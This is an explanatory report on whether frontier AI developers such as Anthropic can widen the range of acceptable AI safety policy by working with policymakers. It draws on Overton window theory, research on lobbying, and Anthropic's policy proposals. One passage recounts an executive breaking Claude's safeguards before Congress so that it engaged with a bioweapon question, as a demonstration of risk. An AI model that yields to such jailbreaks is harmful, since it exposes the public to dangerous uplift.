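# Can AI developers widen the range of acceptable AI safety policy by working with policymakers?

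## What is the Overton window, and how would we know a developer had moved it?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, take part in making the rules that governments consider for them. They testify at hearings, answer consultations, attend summits and meet officials in private. Some of these companies, and some people who back them out of concern for AI safety, argue that this access lets a developer make stricter safety policy politically possible. Critics in the safety movement and in civil society reply that the companies are more likely to soften the rules, or to make weak rules look respectable. Opponents of regulation would prefer that stricter policy remain politically impossible.

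The Overton window, a term from a Michigan think tank, is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. Supporters of the developers say that a company can widen this range or move it toward stricter rules. Whether a company could do so in meetings with government officials depends on what determines the range, and theories disagree about that.

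### Overton's sliding window

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. He worked out the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s to help with fundraising. Donors understood what a gift to a lawmaker was for, but a think tank has no vote in the legislature. His colleague Joseph Lehman recalled in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that the center needed to explain that making a law involves more than the day of the vote.

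The Overton window is the range of policies a politician would consider supporting. In Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, Lehman demonstrates it with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side of a page and a piece of plastic with a hole that shows only 30 to 60. Anyone who wanted a 20 percent tax rate would first have to slide the plastic until it showed 20 to 50. Overton called this the "window of political possibilities", and his colleagues renamed it after him following his death in 2003.

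The numbers stand for policies on a single issue, which Overton ranked by how much government intervention they involve. Lehman (2009) explains that he drew the ranking vertically, with more freedom at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. Russell (2006), the center's earliest article on the idea for a general audience, says politicians stay inside the window because they want to win re-election or leave their party strong for a successor, and voters punish politicians who stray too far from what voters believe. Overton's favorite example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously consider charter schools. As citizens learned about alternatives elsewhere, Russell writes, the upper limit rose until candidates could campaign for charter schools and survive politically.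 The lower limit also rose, making it unwise to push for new restrictions on home schooling.

Lehman writes that policy change follows political change, which in turn follows social change, and that a politician who moves the window alone is "a rare and special case". The Mackinac Center's current explanation describes politicians as followers more than leaders, and says that families, churches, workplaces and the media do most to move the window.

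The evidence for the theory is thin. The center illustrates it with cases whose outcomes are already known, such as Prohibition, which was once federal law and now has virtually no defenders in office. It does not test the theory against cases that might have gone the other way. The center also has a stake in the theory, because think tanks matter if ideas influence voters and voters influence politicians. Lehman agreed when his interviewer at On the Media suggested that the window began as a kind of public-relations notion.

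### What private persuasion could change

Suppose a company convinces the chair of a tax committee, in a private meeting, that 35 percent is a better rate than 55, when both rates are already inside the Overton window. The company has changed her choice, perhaps a very important one, but it has not moved the window. Supporting a rate of 20 percent is as politically risky for her as it was before, because the voters who would punish her for it have heard nothing new. Similarly, if voters would already accept either a weak or a strong reporting rule for AI, a developer's private meeting with a policymaker may affect which one is chosen, but it won't make voters more willing to accept a policy they think is extreme.

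Overton seems to have drawn this conclusion himself. The Tribune's *A political strategy that works*, an opinion column by a fellow think-tanker, reports that he considered meetings with politicians a waste of time and advised meeting donors and voters instead. If he was right, working directly with policymakers is one of the least effective ways for developers to move the window.

The theory does leave room for a developer to move the window by working with policymakers, though. Russell says that the window shifts when opinions change among "politicians and the people in general", and he wants think tanks to educate legislators as well as the public. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes a version in which the limit is what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". Politicians can be wrong about their voters. A developer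 that showed a senator that her constituents already favored inspections of AI companies, or that the industry would not campaign against her for proposing them, might widen the range of policies she is willing to support without changing any voter's mind. Testimony at an open hearing also reaches journalists and voters, so a company can use its access to policymakers to address the public too.

The electoral mechanism should also be weaker on issues with low salience, which get little attention from the public and the press. A legislator has little to fear from voters who will never hear of the bill. Party leaders, donors and the affected industry then do more to set the limits of acceptable policy, and insiders matter more than they do in Overton's theory.

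### Insiders who set the agenda

Political scientists had described such insiders long before Overton. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized colleagues for studying power only where somebody makes a decision. They argued that powerful groups also engage in "nondecision-making", working on a community's values, institutions and procedures so that only "safe" issues come up. If no committee schedules a hearing for a bill, the bill never gets a vote, and a researcher who counts votes will miss whoever kept it off the calendar. Insiders who control the agenda this way can shape the range of options directly, whatever voters think.

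However, Bachrach and Baratz explain only how insiders keep the range narrow, and the developers' supporters also need to show how insiders could widen it. A developer with that kind of control over the agenda could let a strict proposal through, but it could also block one, which would be harder to detect. The concept is also hard to use in empirical research. *Nondecisions and Power* (*The American Political Science Review*, 1975) makes this objection, and adds that the concept conflates covert control by particular people with a general bias in how institutions work. If a legislature never discusses licenses for AI models, a lobbyist may have prevented the discussion, or no one may have thought of the idea.

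The political scientist John Kingdon gives insiders a more hopeful role in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which sets out what scholars now call the Multiple Streams Framework. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The framework has three parallel streams: problems that need attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the will to act. An issue reaches the agenda when the three meet. A "policy entrepreneur" brings them together, for example by having a worked-out proposal ready when an accident makes the problem urgent. Such people may be visible, like lobbyists and advocates, or hidden, like analysts and researchers, according to Brookings' *From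 agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), and a frontier developer employs both kinds.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, Kingdon found that interest groups block change more often than they promote new agenda items, while academics, researchers and consultants affect the list of alternatives more than the agenda. In his account, public opinion mainly limits what people consider possible, which is close to Overton's view. On Kingdon's theory, then, the best case for a developer is that its researchers draft a workable audit regime and later events create demand for it. The theory is also loose enough to fit almost any story after the fact. Cairney, who uses the framework himself, complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) that most scholars apply it superficially and never connect its concepts to their results.

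### Access, influence and a shift in the range

Much of the argument about AI developers goes wrong because people confuse access, influence and a shift in the range of acceptable policies. A company has access when officials hear it, whether or not anything changes as a result. It has influence when a policy's content or fate would have been different without it. It shifts the range when it changes which policies mainstream politicians can support without undue political risk.

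If a developer's staff meet the sponsor of a disclosure bill four times, they have access. If the sponsor then adds protection for employees who report dangers, and would not have done so otherwise, the developer has influenced the bill's text. If, two years later, legislators from both parties who used to call mandatory inspections an attack on innovation are drafting inspection bills, the range of acceptable policy has shifted, though the company may have had nothing to do with it. Research on lobbying has tried to measure how often access turns into influence. That influence need not favor safety, since it includes regulatory capture, in which policy favors the industry's interests over the public's.

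Bachrach and Baratz define "influence" more narrowly, as changing someone's course of action without any threat of severe loss. They call it "power" when such a threat causes the change. By their definitions, a company that wins an amendment with a good technical argument has used influence, while one that wins it by threatening to leave the state has used power. The broader definition covers both, but the difference matters when a developer claims credit for persuading someone.

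### A metaphor without a measure

The main weakness of the Overton window is that there is no agreed way to find its edges. The person holding Overton's plastic chose the range of 30 to 60. Laura Marsh, writing in The New Republic, points out that American voters have split so far that Republicans and Democrats each have their own window, and there is no national one. She adds that talk of moving the window draws attention to a handful of activists and away from the voters whose opinions change.

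Researchers who measure a "window" measure different things. *POW* (2025) treats it as the set of views that are socially acceptable to express, and maps it for 28 language models by eliciting the most extreme positions each will take on a political questionnaire. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) simulates online debate with two windows. The "hard" window has a fixed width *w* centered on zero, and a person who expresses an attitude further than *w*/2 from the center incurs a penalty. The "soft" window runs from the lowest to the highest attitude that a person remembers others expressing. One person expressing an extreme attitude widens the soft window for everyone who remembers it but doesn't change the hard window. A developer's speech in favor of strict regulation would therefore count as a shift only under the soft definition.

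In popular usage, the term also describes an activist's tactic of demanding something outrageous so that a milder demand looks moderate. Lehman told On the Media that this misunderstands the idea, which is "not a negotiating technique". Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this usage the "Mutant Overton Window".

### The scale of strictness

To say that the range has moved, we need at least a ranking of policies. The scale below is original to this report, and political scientists have not validated it. Higher numbers mean more government control, the reverse of Overton's ordering, and do not imply better policy.

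| Step | Type of policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Barring states from regulating | Congress forbids US states to enforce their own AI laws (preemption) |
| 1 | Voluntary pledges | A company promises a government to test its models before release and faces no legal penalty if it does not |
| 2 | Disclosure duties | A law makes developers publish their safety frameworks, the policies that say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them |
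| 3 | Mandatory independent audits | A law makes developers admit outside inspectors, who check whether they follow those frameworks |
| 4 | Government power to block a release | An agency can refuse to let a company release a model that fails a safety test |
| 5 | An enforced slowdown or pause | A law or treaty limits the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, with penalties for breaking the limit |

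A bill will not always fit on one step. A federal law could require disclosure and bar states from going further, which would put it on both step 2 and step 0. A disclosure law with heavy fines may also constrain a company more than an audit law that nobody enforces. The scale ranks the kind of control a government claims, so judging a law still requires reading its details.

### Four tests of a shift

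The first test is whether mainstream politicians propose the option. One sponsor is not enough because, according to Lehman, a politician who steps outside the window may be a rare leader who can shift it themselves, or may be heading for a very hard re-election campaign. Several sponsors with safe careers are better evidence, especially if they come from more than one party.

A second sign is a change in what opponents say. While mandatory audits are outside the window, critics argue that the state should not inspect AI companies at all. Once audits are inside it, the same critics argue about who should pay the auditor and how often audits should happen. This sign can mislead, since an opponent who expects to lose may argue over details to weaken the bill.

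The third test, and the easiest to check, is whether the policy becomes law. The New York Times' *How the Politically Unthinkable Can Become Mainstream* notes that the window can move without the policies in question passing. A policy that does pass can later fall out of the window again, as Prohibition did. A law may also pass without the window having moved, because voters would have tolerated it all along and no one had tried.

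The fourth test is whether the option would have become acceptable without the developer. This is by far the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stayed away. Overton's own proposals show the difficulty. He proposed private prisons and school choice, and Michigan later adopted both. Yet when On the Media asked Marsh whether he deserved the credit, she called it "kind of absurd" to say that he had done it all by himself, since the state's politics already leaned that way and Betsy DeVos, an active figure there, was also campaigning for school choice. The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) raises a similar problem with its example of drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 and lobbied for stricter limits, public attitudes hardened over decades, and all 50 states now have tough penalties.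 The article does not separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the change in attitudes.

Bachrach and Baratz describe a trap that applies to companies in particular, which they call the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that a majority already likes, Congress will pass them all, and the president will look powerful without having any power over it. A developer that endorses a disclosure law only once it has the votes to pass will have the same perfect record. Its successful endorsements are then better evidence of its skill at forecasting than of its influence. A company's record can also understate its influence, since a company that asks for step 4 and loses may have made step 3 easier to pass.

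The people who know most about what happened in a private meeting are poor witnesses to it, because the company would like the credit and the official would like to appear independent. Bachrach and Baratz thought that researchers could still infer why people acted by closely observing what they did, as courts infer intent, though they warned that there is no shortcut. For an AI developer, useful observations would include when it backed a policy compared with when mainstream politicians did, how the drafts of a bill changed after its meetings, and whether it gave anything up by taking the position. The best evidence would come from comparing two similar legislatures, one where a developer backed a step that lawmakers had been refusing and one where no developer did.

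## Why do some developers want a seat at the table?

Some people build advanced AI even though they believe it could cause a catastrophe. They justify this partly on political grounds, arguing that a developer that worries about safety can use its seat at the table, meaning its regular access to policymakers, to ask for stricter rules. Supporters of this argument usually have in mind Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

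Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Regulators give more weight to the views of large AI companies than to those of activists.
2. Only a frontier developer has both that standing and the technical knowledge to advise on the most capable models.
3. A developer that cares about safety will use its standing to ask for stricter rules.
4. The gain in policy outweighs the harm of adding another competitor to the race to build powerful AI.

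The conclusion needs all four. A company could have excellent access and deep knowledge, for example, and spend both on asking for weak rules.

### Who makes the argument

People seem to make this argument more in conversation than in print. When someone asked on a web forum for AI safety researchers whether the argument was common enough to deserve a post, one person said they had occasionally made it, several had heard it, and one could not recall hearing it. These replies are too few to show how common the argument is, but they suggest that Anthropic's critics did not invent it.

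Anthropic's founding statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), instead justifies the company by the needs of research. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. The company admits that safety-motivated research could speed the deployment of dangerous technology. The statement discusses politics mainly in the worst of its three scenarios, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

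The company did not explain why those institutions would listen. Andy Matuschak, who published notes on the statement, complained that it contained nothing about how Anthropic would relate to governments, whether other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or the incentives that would push its founders and funders to accelerate.

Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, gave part of the reason in a 2023 online comment. He expected that as the stakes rose, policymakers would give more weight to advice from labs that had "showed up" for them before it was strategic to do so. His team therefore tried to satisfy every request for help, however minor the official or the country. Clark was counting on goodwill to get a hearing, whereas the usual argument relies on the company's size.

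Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued more broadly that if a company can stay competitive while doing things safely, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have an incentive to do the same. He named the regulatory environment and the preferences of job-seekers and customers as sources of that pull. Anthropic calls the result a "race to the top". The claim is mostly about what rivals will copy, and a company could exert this kind of pull without working with policymakers.

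The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller version of the argument when he explained why he was joining Anthropic after leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do some good things, such as modeling good practice in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. But he also puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and says a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

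### Knowledge, motive and the race

Researchers who study lobbying can test whether officials listen more to companies than to activists. Whether the other premises hold depends more on the particular developer.

Frontier developers know things that outsiders don't, because they see a model months before the public does and can study it in ways that customers can't. Anthropic's *Policy* page describes this as a "front-row seat" to the technology. But the same page says that the company submits its systems before release to government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Officials with their own testers depend less on what a company chooses to tell them. Anthropic wants governments to build more testing capacity, and if they do, they should need its advice less.

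The premise about motive is more contentious. One commenter in the forum thread thought the argument was good but doubted that Anthropic was aligned enough with safety to make it work, since the company had not seriously pushed for a coordinated pause. Another reply pointed to a conflict of interest, since a developer can use its information advantage to persuade officials that nobody else is worth consulting, and so end up regulating itself. Carlsmith, too, thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic did, although he didn't know the details of its advocacy. He also reports the view that companies have strong incentives to resist any restraint on AI development, because it would restrain their own behavior. He accepts that such restraint is extremely important but does not think people must work for it from outside.

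People in AI safety have argued about the race since Anthropic's first product. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the competition. The reader found this hard to reconcile with the release of Claude, which seemed more advanced than any public model at the time, and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating progress by racing each other. Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If that is accurate, the company did give up a lead for a while, but the account doesn't cover how much faster rivals moved once Claude was on the market.

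Carlsmith feels worse about an imagined AI industry without Anthropic than about the current one, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. His comparison counts all of the company's benefits, including its research, so better policy doesn't have to outweigh the harm of extra competition by itself. Someone who thinks the research already justifies the company doesn't need the argument about access, while someone who thinks the research is worth little would need the policy gains to be very large.

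### What a developer could do with its seat

The simplest reason to want a seat is to supply expertise. Clark said his team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change as they grow and what that means for safety. It also spent time on the Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, because it thought existing tests of AI safety were poor and NIST could standardize better ones. This kind of work can determine whether a rule is usable. But it widens the range of acceptable policy only if politicians were avoiding a rule because they thought nobody could make it work.

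A developer can also speak against its own interest. Clark recalled that while demonstrating Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, he broke the model's safeguards and got it to engage with a question about making rabies airborne. People tend to believe a salesman who points out a fault in his own product. They have the same reason to believe a company that asks for regulation, provided the rule would burden that company at least as much as its rivals.

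When Anthropic proposed strict federal rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), answers part of the charge by exempting start-ups. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But it would require every covered company to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic already does, so compliance would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a large rival with weaker safety practices.

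A developer might also use a seat at the table to break the industry's united front. If every developer tells a legislator that no company could comply with a bill, she has little basis for disputing it. If one developer says it could comply, the others need a better objection. The first developer to break ranks may also make it easier for the next. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His proposal is step 4 on the scale of strictness, or step 5 if the watchdog could enforce the slowdown. A month earlier, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he was encouraged to see Anthropic's peers come around to positions it had advocated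 for years.

The order of events fits the idea that Anthropic made it easier for Hassabis to speak, but he had reasons of his own. In June he had already told a Stanford audience that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and wanted "smart regulation" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He may have spoken simply because he had watched the same models improve.

Lawmakers also find it easier to require a practice that already exists. A company that has published a safety framework and stayed in business shows that others could do the same. The race to the top is supposed to help because each developer that copies the practice makes a legal requirement look more ordinary.

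Without a law, voluntary copying may be slow or incomplete. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Steven Adler (2025), who writes the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI, points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own. He accepts that competition creates pressure to be safer, but argues that pressure on the average company doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices the "adoption problem", so he wants to pair the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices for everyone. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race would be enough.

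Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic about competition. He argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. He and Adler may be thinking of different faults. Customers notice within days when a chatbot becomes untrustworthy, and Adler agrees that companies then hurry to fix it. But few customers would cancel a subscription because the model might help a stranger make a pathogen. For such risks, the case for minimum legal standards seems much stronger to me than the case for relying on the market.

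Finally, a developer can show officials evidence of danger, as Anthropic said in 2023 that it would. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in 2026, some of them in widely used operating systems and web browsers. Amodei believes this proved beyond doubt that AI models now matter to national strategy. No activist could have produced such evidence, but a developer has to build a dangerous system before it can demonstrate the danger.

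### Asking only for what is feasible

A developer with a seat still has to decide how much to ask for, and Anthropic's leaders long favored asking for little. In 2024 Clark looked back on GPT-2, a language model whose announcement he had helped write at OpenAI. He had come to believe that in policy "a little goes a long way". He thought it was better to push a couple of ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on ideas designed for only one. He still trusted the idea that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

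He had two fears about asking for more. The first was that governments rarely give power back, so any power they receive today becomes the minimum they will hold later. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged reactor construction. The second was that asking for more would provoke a backlash. People who expect a catastrophe, he wrote, can fail to see how unpopular and unreasonable their proposals sound to everyone else, and by pressing them they strengthen a large opposition. For these reasons, he increasingly disagreed with proposals to require licenses for AI development and to shut it down temporarily worldwide, which correspond roughly to steps 4 and 5.

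The fear of backlash is plausible, and research on public opinion could test it. The ratchet, the claim that governments don't give up power once they have it, is less plausible as a general rule. Prohibition gave the US government enormous power over the sale of alcohol, which it later gave up.

Amodei gives a similar explanation for Anthropic's restraint. He writes that the company and many other safety advocates concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and the company settled on disclosure duties (step 2).

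By June 2026 Amodei wanted much more. He now proposes that the United States regulate frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. In the accompanying framework, Anthropic adds that developers should publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review that identified any disagreements with the developer. Anthropic also opposes federal preemption of state law unless Congress first enacts rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

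The power to block releases is the least definite part. Anthropic presents "a range of options" and says that governments could begin with a lighter touch. Under the approach it describes, an agency could act when a developer had skipped a required report, when the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or when an assessment found that a deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Optional safeguards include a rule that the agency may not act on its own assessment of risk and a requirement that it go to court for each remedy. This approach is a weaker form of step 4 than the comparison with aviation suggests, because an AI developer would not have to wait for the agency's approval, whereas an aircraft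 maker needs a certificate before airlines can carry passengers in a new design.

One objection to this history is that a company does not move the Overton window by asking only for what seems possible. Disclosure laws were presumably already acceptable when Anthropic backed them, or they would not have seemed possible. Helping to pass one may be useful, but it does not make supporting audits any safer for politicians.

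Amodei replies that stricter rules would have been bad rules. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety framework, where requirements fixed in advance can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. He gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. The 95 percent figure is illustrative, but anyone drafting rules for a technology that changes every few months faces this problem.

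Still, Amodei's two reasons for restraint have different implications. If strict rules were unwise in 2024, Anthropic had no reason to widen the window toward them and lost nothing by holding back. If they were wise but politically impossible, Anthropic had unusual standing to argue for them in public, and by holding back it gave up its best chance to make them possible. There was also a middle course, which was a law that gives an agency authority and lets it write and revise the tests as knowledge improves. Anthropic's framework does this in part, since an agency would review which developers the rules cover at least once a year. Uncertainty about the tests is a poor objection to such a law. Clark's worry about handing governments power is a better one, so the case for restraint in 2024 rests more on his ratchet than Amodei suggests in his essay.

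Anthropic did ask for something outside the window in its June proposals, which Axios judged went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei thought policymakers had become unusually open to action, and he credited visible evidence of AI's risks, its early economic effects and a public backlash against unregulated AI. By his account, the window had begun to move before Anthropic asked for more. He is again cautious about going further. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and may then need more aggressive measures, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

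### Testing the premises

Researchers can test the claim that regulators favor large companies by comparing how often officials adopt requests from companies with how often they adopt those from advocacy groups. They would have to allow for companies that request only what officials already plan to do. Researchers can also test the claim that developers have unique knowledge, case by case. If a government institute had already found the same dangerous capability in its own tests, the developer's briefing added little.

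Public records give partial evidence of a developer's motives. Anyone can compare a company's public letters with the text of a bill to see whether its requests made the bill stricter or weaker. Private meetings are much harder to check. Even Carlsmith, a sympathetic and well-connected observer, did not know what Anthropic was asking for in them.

The claim that the gain outweighs the harm is the hardest to settle with evidence. Nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic, although the timing of rivals' releases might show whether they sped up in response to Anthropic. Even with perfect data, people would have to decide how many months of faster AI progress they would accept in exchange for an audit law, which depends on how dangerous they think that progress is.

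## What does access to policymakers buy?

The case for seeking access to policymakers assumes that officials listen to large companies and act on what they hear. Political scientists have studied both assumptions for decades, mostly in the United States and on subjects far from AI. They have good evidence that money helps people get meetings with senior officials, but much weaker evidence that meetings or money decide what becomes law.

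### Getting the meeting

In 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members, who had all donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, turned these requests into a randomized experiment. The email to a third of the offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the otherwise identical email to the rest called them "constituents".

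The donor label helped the visitors meet more senior people. They met a member of Congress or a chief of staff in 12.5 percent of the offices told they were donors (about 8 of 64), compared with 2.4 percent of the other offices (about 3 of 127). These counts are small, but if the label had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The label did little to help the visitors get a meeting of any kind. Of the offices told they were donors, 48.4 percent agreed to one, compared with 43.3 percent of the rest.

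Kalla and Broockman don't claim that the better meetings changed anything. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. All the visitors were activists, so the study couldn't compare activists with companies. Kalla and Broockman expect that corporate executives would get at least as large an advantage, but they didn't test this. The offices may also have valued the donors for reasons other than money, such as greater expertise or stronger views on the issue. If expertise was the reason, a developer's technical knowledge could get it the same access without a donation.

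### Who wins in Washington

The most thorough study of what happens after the meeting is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They drew a random sample of Washington lobbyists, weighted toward the most active organizations, and asked each one what they had worked on most recently. The answers gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. They grouped the participants into 214 "sides", each with a shared goal, and followed every issue for about four years from 1999 onward. Most earlier research had looked at famous fights or final votes, which are a poor guide to ordinary lobbying because most proposals never become famous or reach a final vote.

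Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. Where policy had changed after four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Having more money or lobbyists than the other side didn't seem to help much. The side with more resources won about half the time (45 to 56 percent, depending on the measure). According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than five percent of the difference between success and failure.

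Money may still be useful. Rich organizations often face rich opponents, and they often have poorer allies, who get the same result they do. For example, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign against a 3 percent excise tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to be its public face. The campaign failed. The wealthy may also have won earlier policy fights. If so, existing policy already suits them, and a study of attempts to change it will miss those wins.

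Baumgartner and colleagues therefore also compared each side's resources with those of its opponents, holding several other factors constant. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the chance that defenders of existing policy would keep it for two years from 76 to 94 percent. For those who wanted change, the same move raised the chance of getting at least some of it from 17 to 32 percent, but this advantage had faded after four years. The president's position mattered more, as defenders' chance of keeping existing policy fell from 88 to 29 percent when the administration wanted to change it.

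Where no law requires audits, a developer that asks for them is trying to change policy, while rivals who oppose them only have to block the change. These figures suggest the developer would usually lose, even with more money than its rivals. The same bias toward existing policy would help protect state AI laws from a company that asked Congress to override them, unless the president took the company's side.

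### The details of federal rules

When Congress passes a law, it often leaves the details to an agency. An audit law might let the agency decide which auditors count as independent and what they may see, which could weaken a strict law. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final rule.

Businesses seem to do better in agency rulemaking than in Congress. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. By contrast, earlier studies had found little sign of a bias toward business.

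Agencies must also send important rules to the White House for review, which gives lobbyists another chance to change them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 such rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied on it, but not when only public interest groups did. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, counted 65 percent of participants in meetings with lobbyists during these reviews as industry representatives and 12 percent as public interest groups. Rules discussed in a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change than other rules. That figure probably overstates the meetings' effect, since lobbyists have the most reason to request one when a rule still looks open to change.

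More recent research suggests that comments have less influence. A study of 854 federal rules by the political scientist Alexander Love found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. An agency could therefore discuss a developer's comment at length in a final rule without having changed the rule because of it.

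### Whose evidence reaches AI regulators

Developers' supporters say these companies know things no one else does. If so, one might expect the companies to supply much of the evidence when agencies ask for comments on AI. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

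Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which represent businesses, cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual firms, which may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

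Tran and colleagues also looked for organizations that cited their own work. Businesses did not stand out, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis made 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 percent of those citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

The findings are evidence against the idea that companies simply overwhelm regulators with technical literature. They are weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the business category includes firms of every kind. The count of references also leaves out unpublished test results that a developer describes without a citation, though these may be what an agency lacks. Companies can also supply evidence in private briefings.

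To interpret the results, Tran and colleagues distinguish "honest brokers", who broaden the options policymakers consider, from "issue advocates", who narrow them. They place civil society groups among the honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source. This seems too generous, since an advocacy group can cite laws, papers and news articles that all support a single policy. The data do not record which policies a comment supports, or whether the evidence influenced regulators.

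If businesses influence AI rules as much as Yackee and Yackee found they influenced earlier rules, they probably don't do it by citing more research. Agencies may care more about whether a company can comply with a rule or will sue over it.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed an explanation in their 2006 article "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy". Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist gives an ally research, political intelligence and labor so she can do more of what she already wants to do.

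A senator's office has to divide its time much as a household divides its budget. Suppose it has 40 hours a week and spends 10 on AI audits and 30 on housing. If a lobbyist offers 10 hours of work that is useful only for audits, the total rises to 50 hours. The senator might leave her staff's hours as they are, so that audits get 20 hours. Or she could move some of her staff's time to housing, so that audits get 17 hours and housing gets 33. Audits receive more work in both cases, though her opinion of them has not changed. A senator who opposes audits would have no use for the help.

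Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. Lobbyists mostly worked with allied officials, and about 40 percent of the advocates the study identified were in government. One organization began a campaign by sorting the House into 223 opponents, 131 supporters and 81 members in between. Its allies in Congress then approached the undecided members. Legislators did much of the persuading that took place, so a subsidy to one legislator can help convert another.

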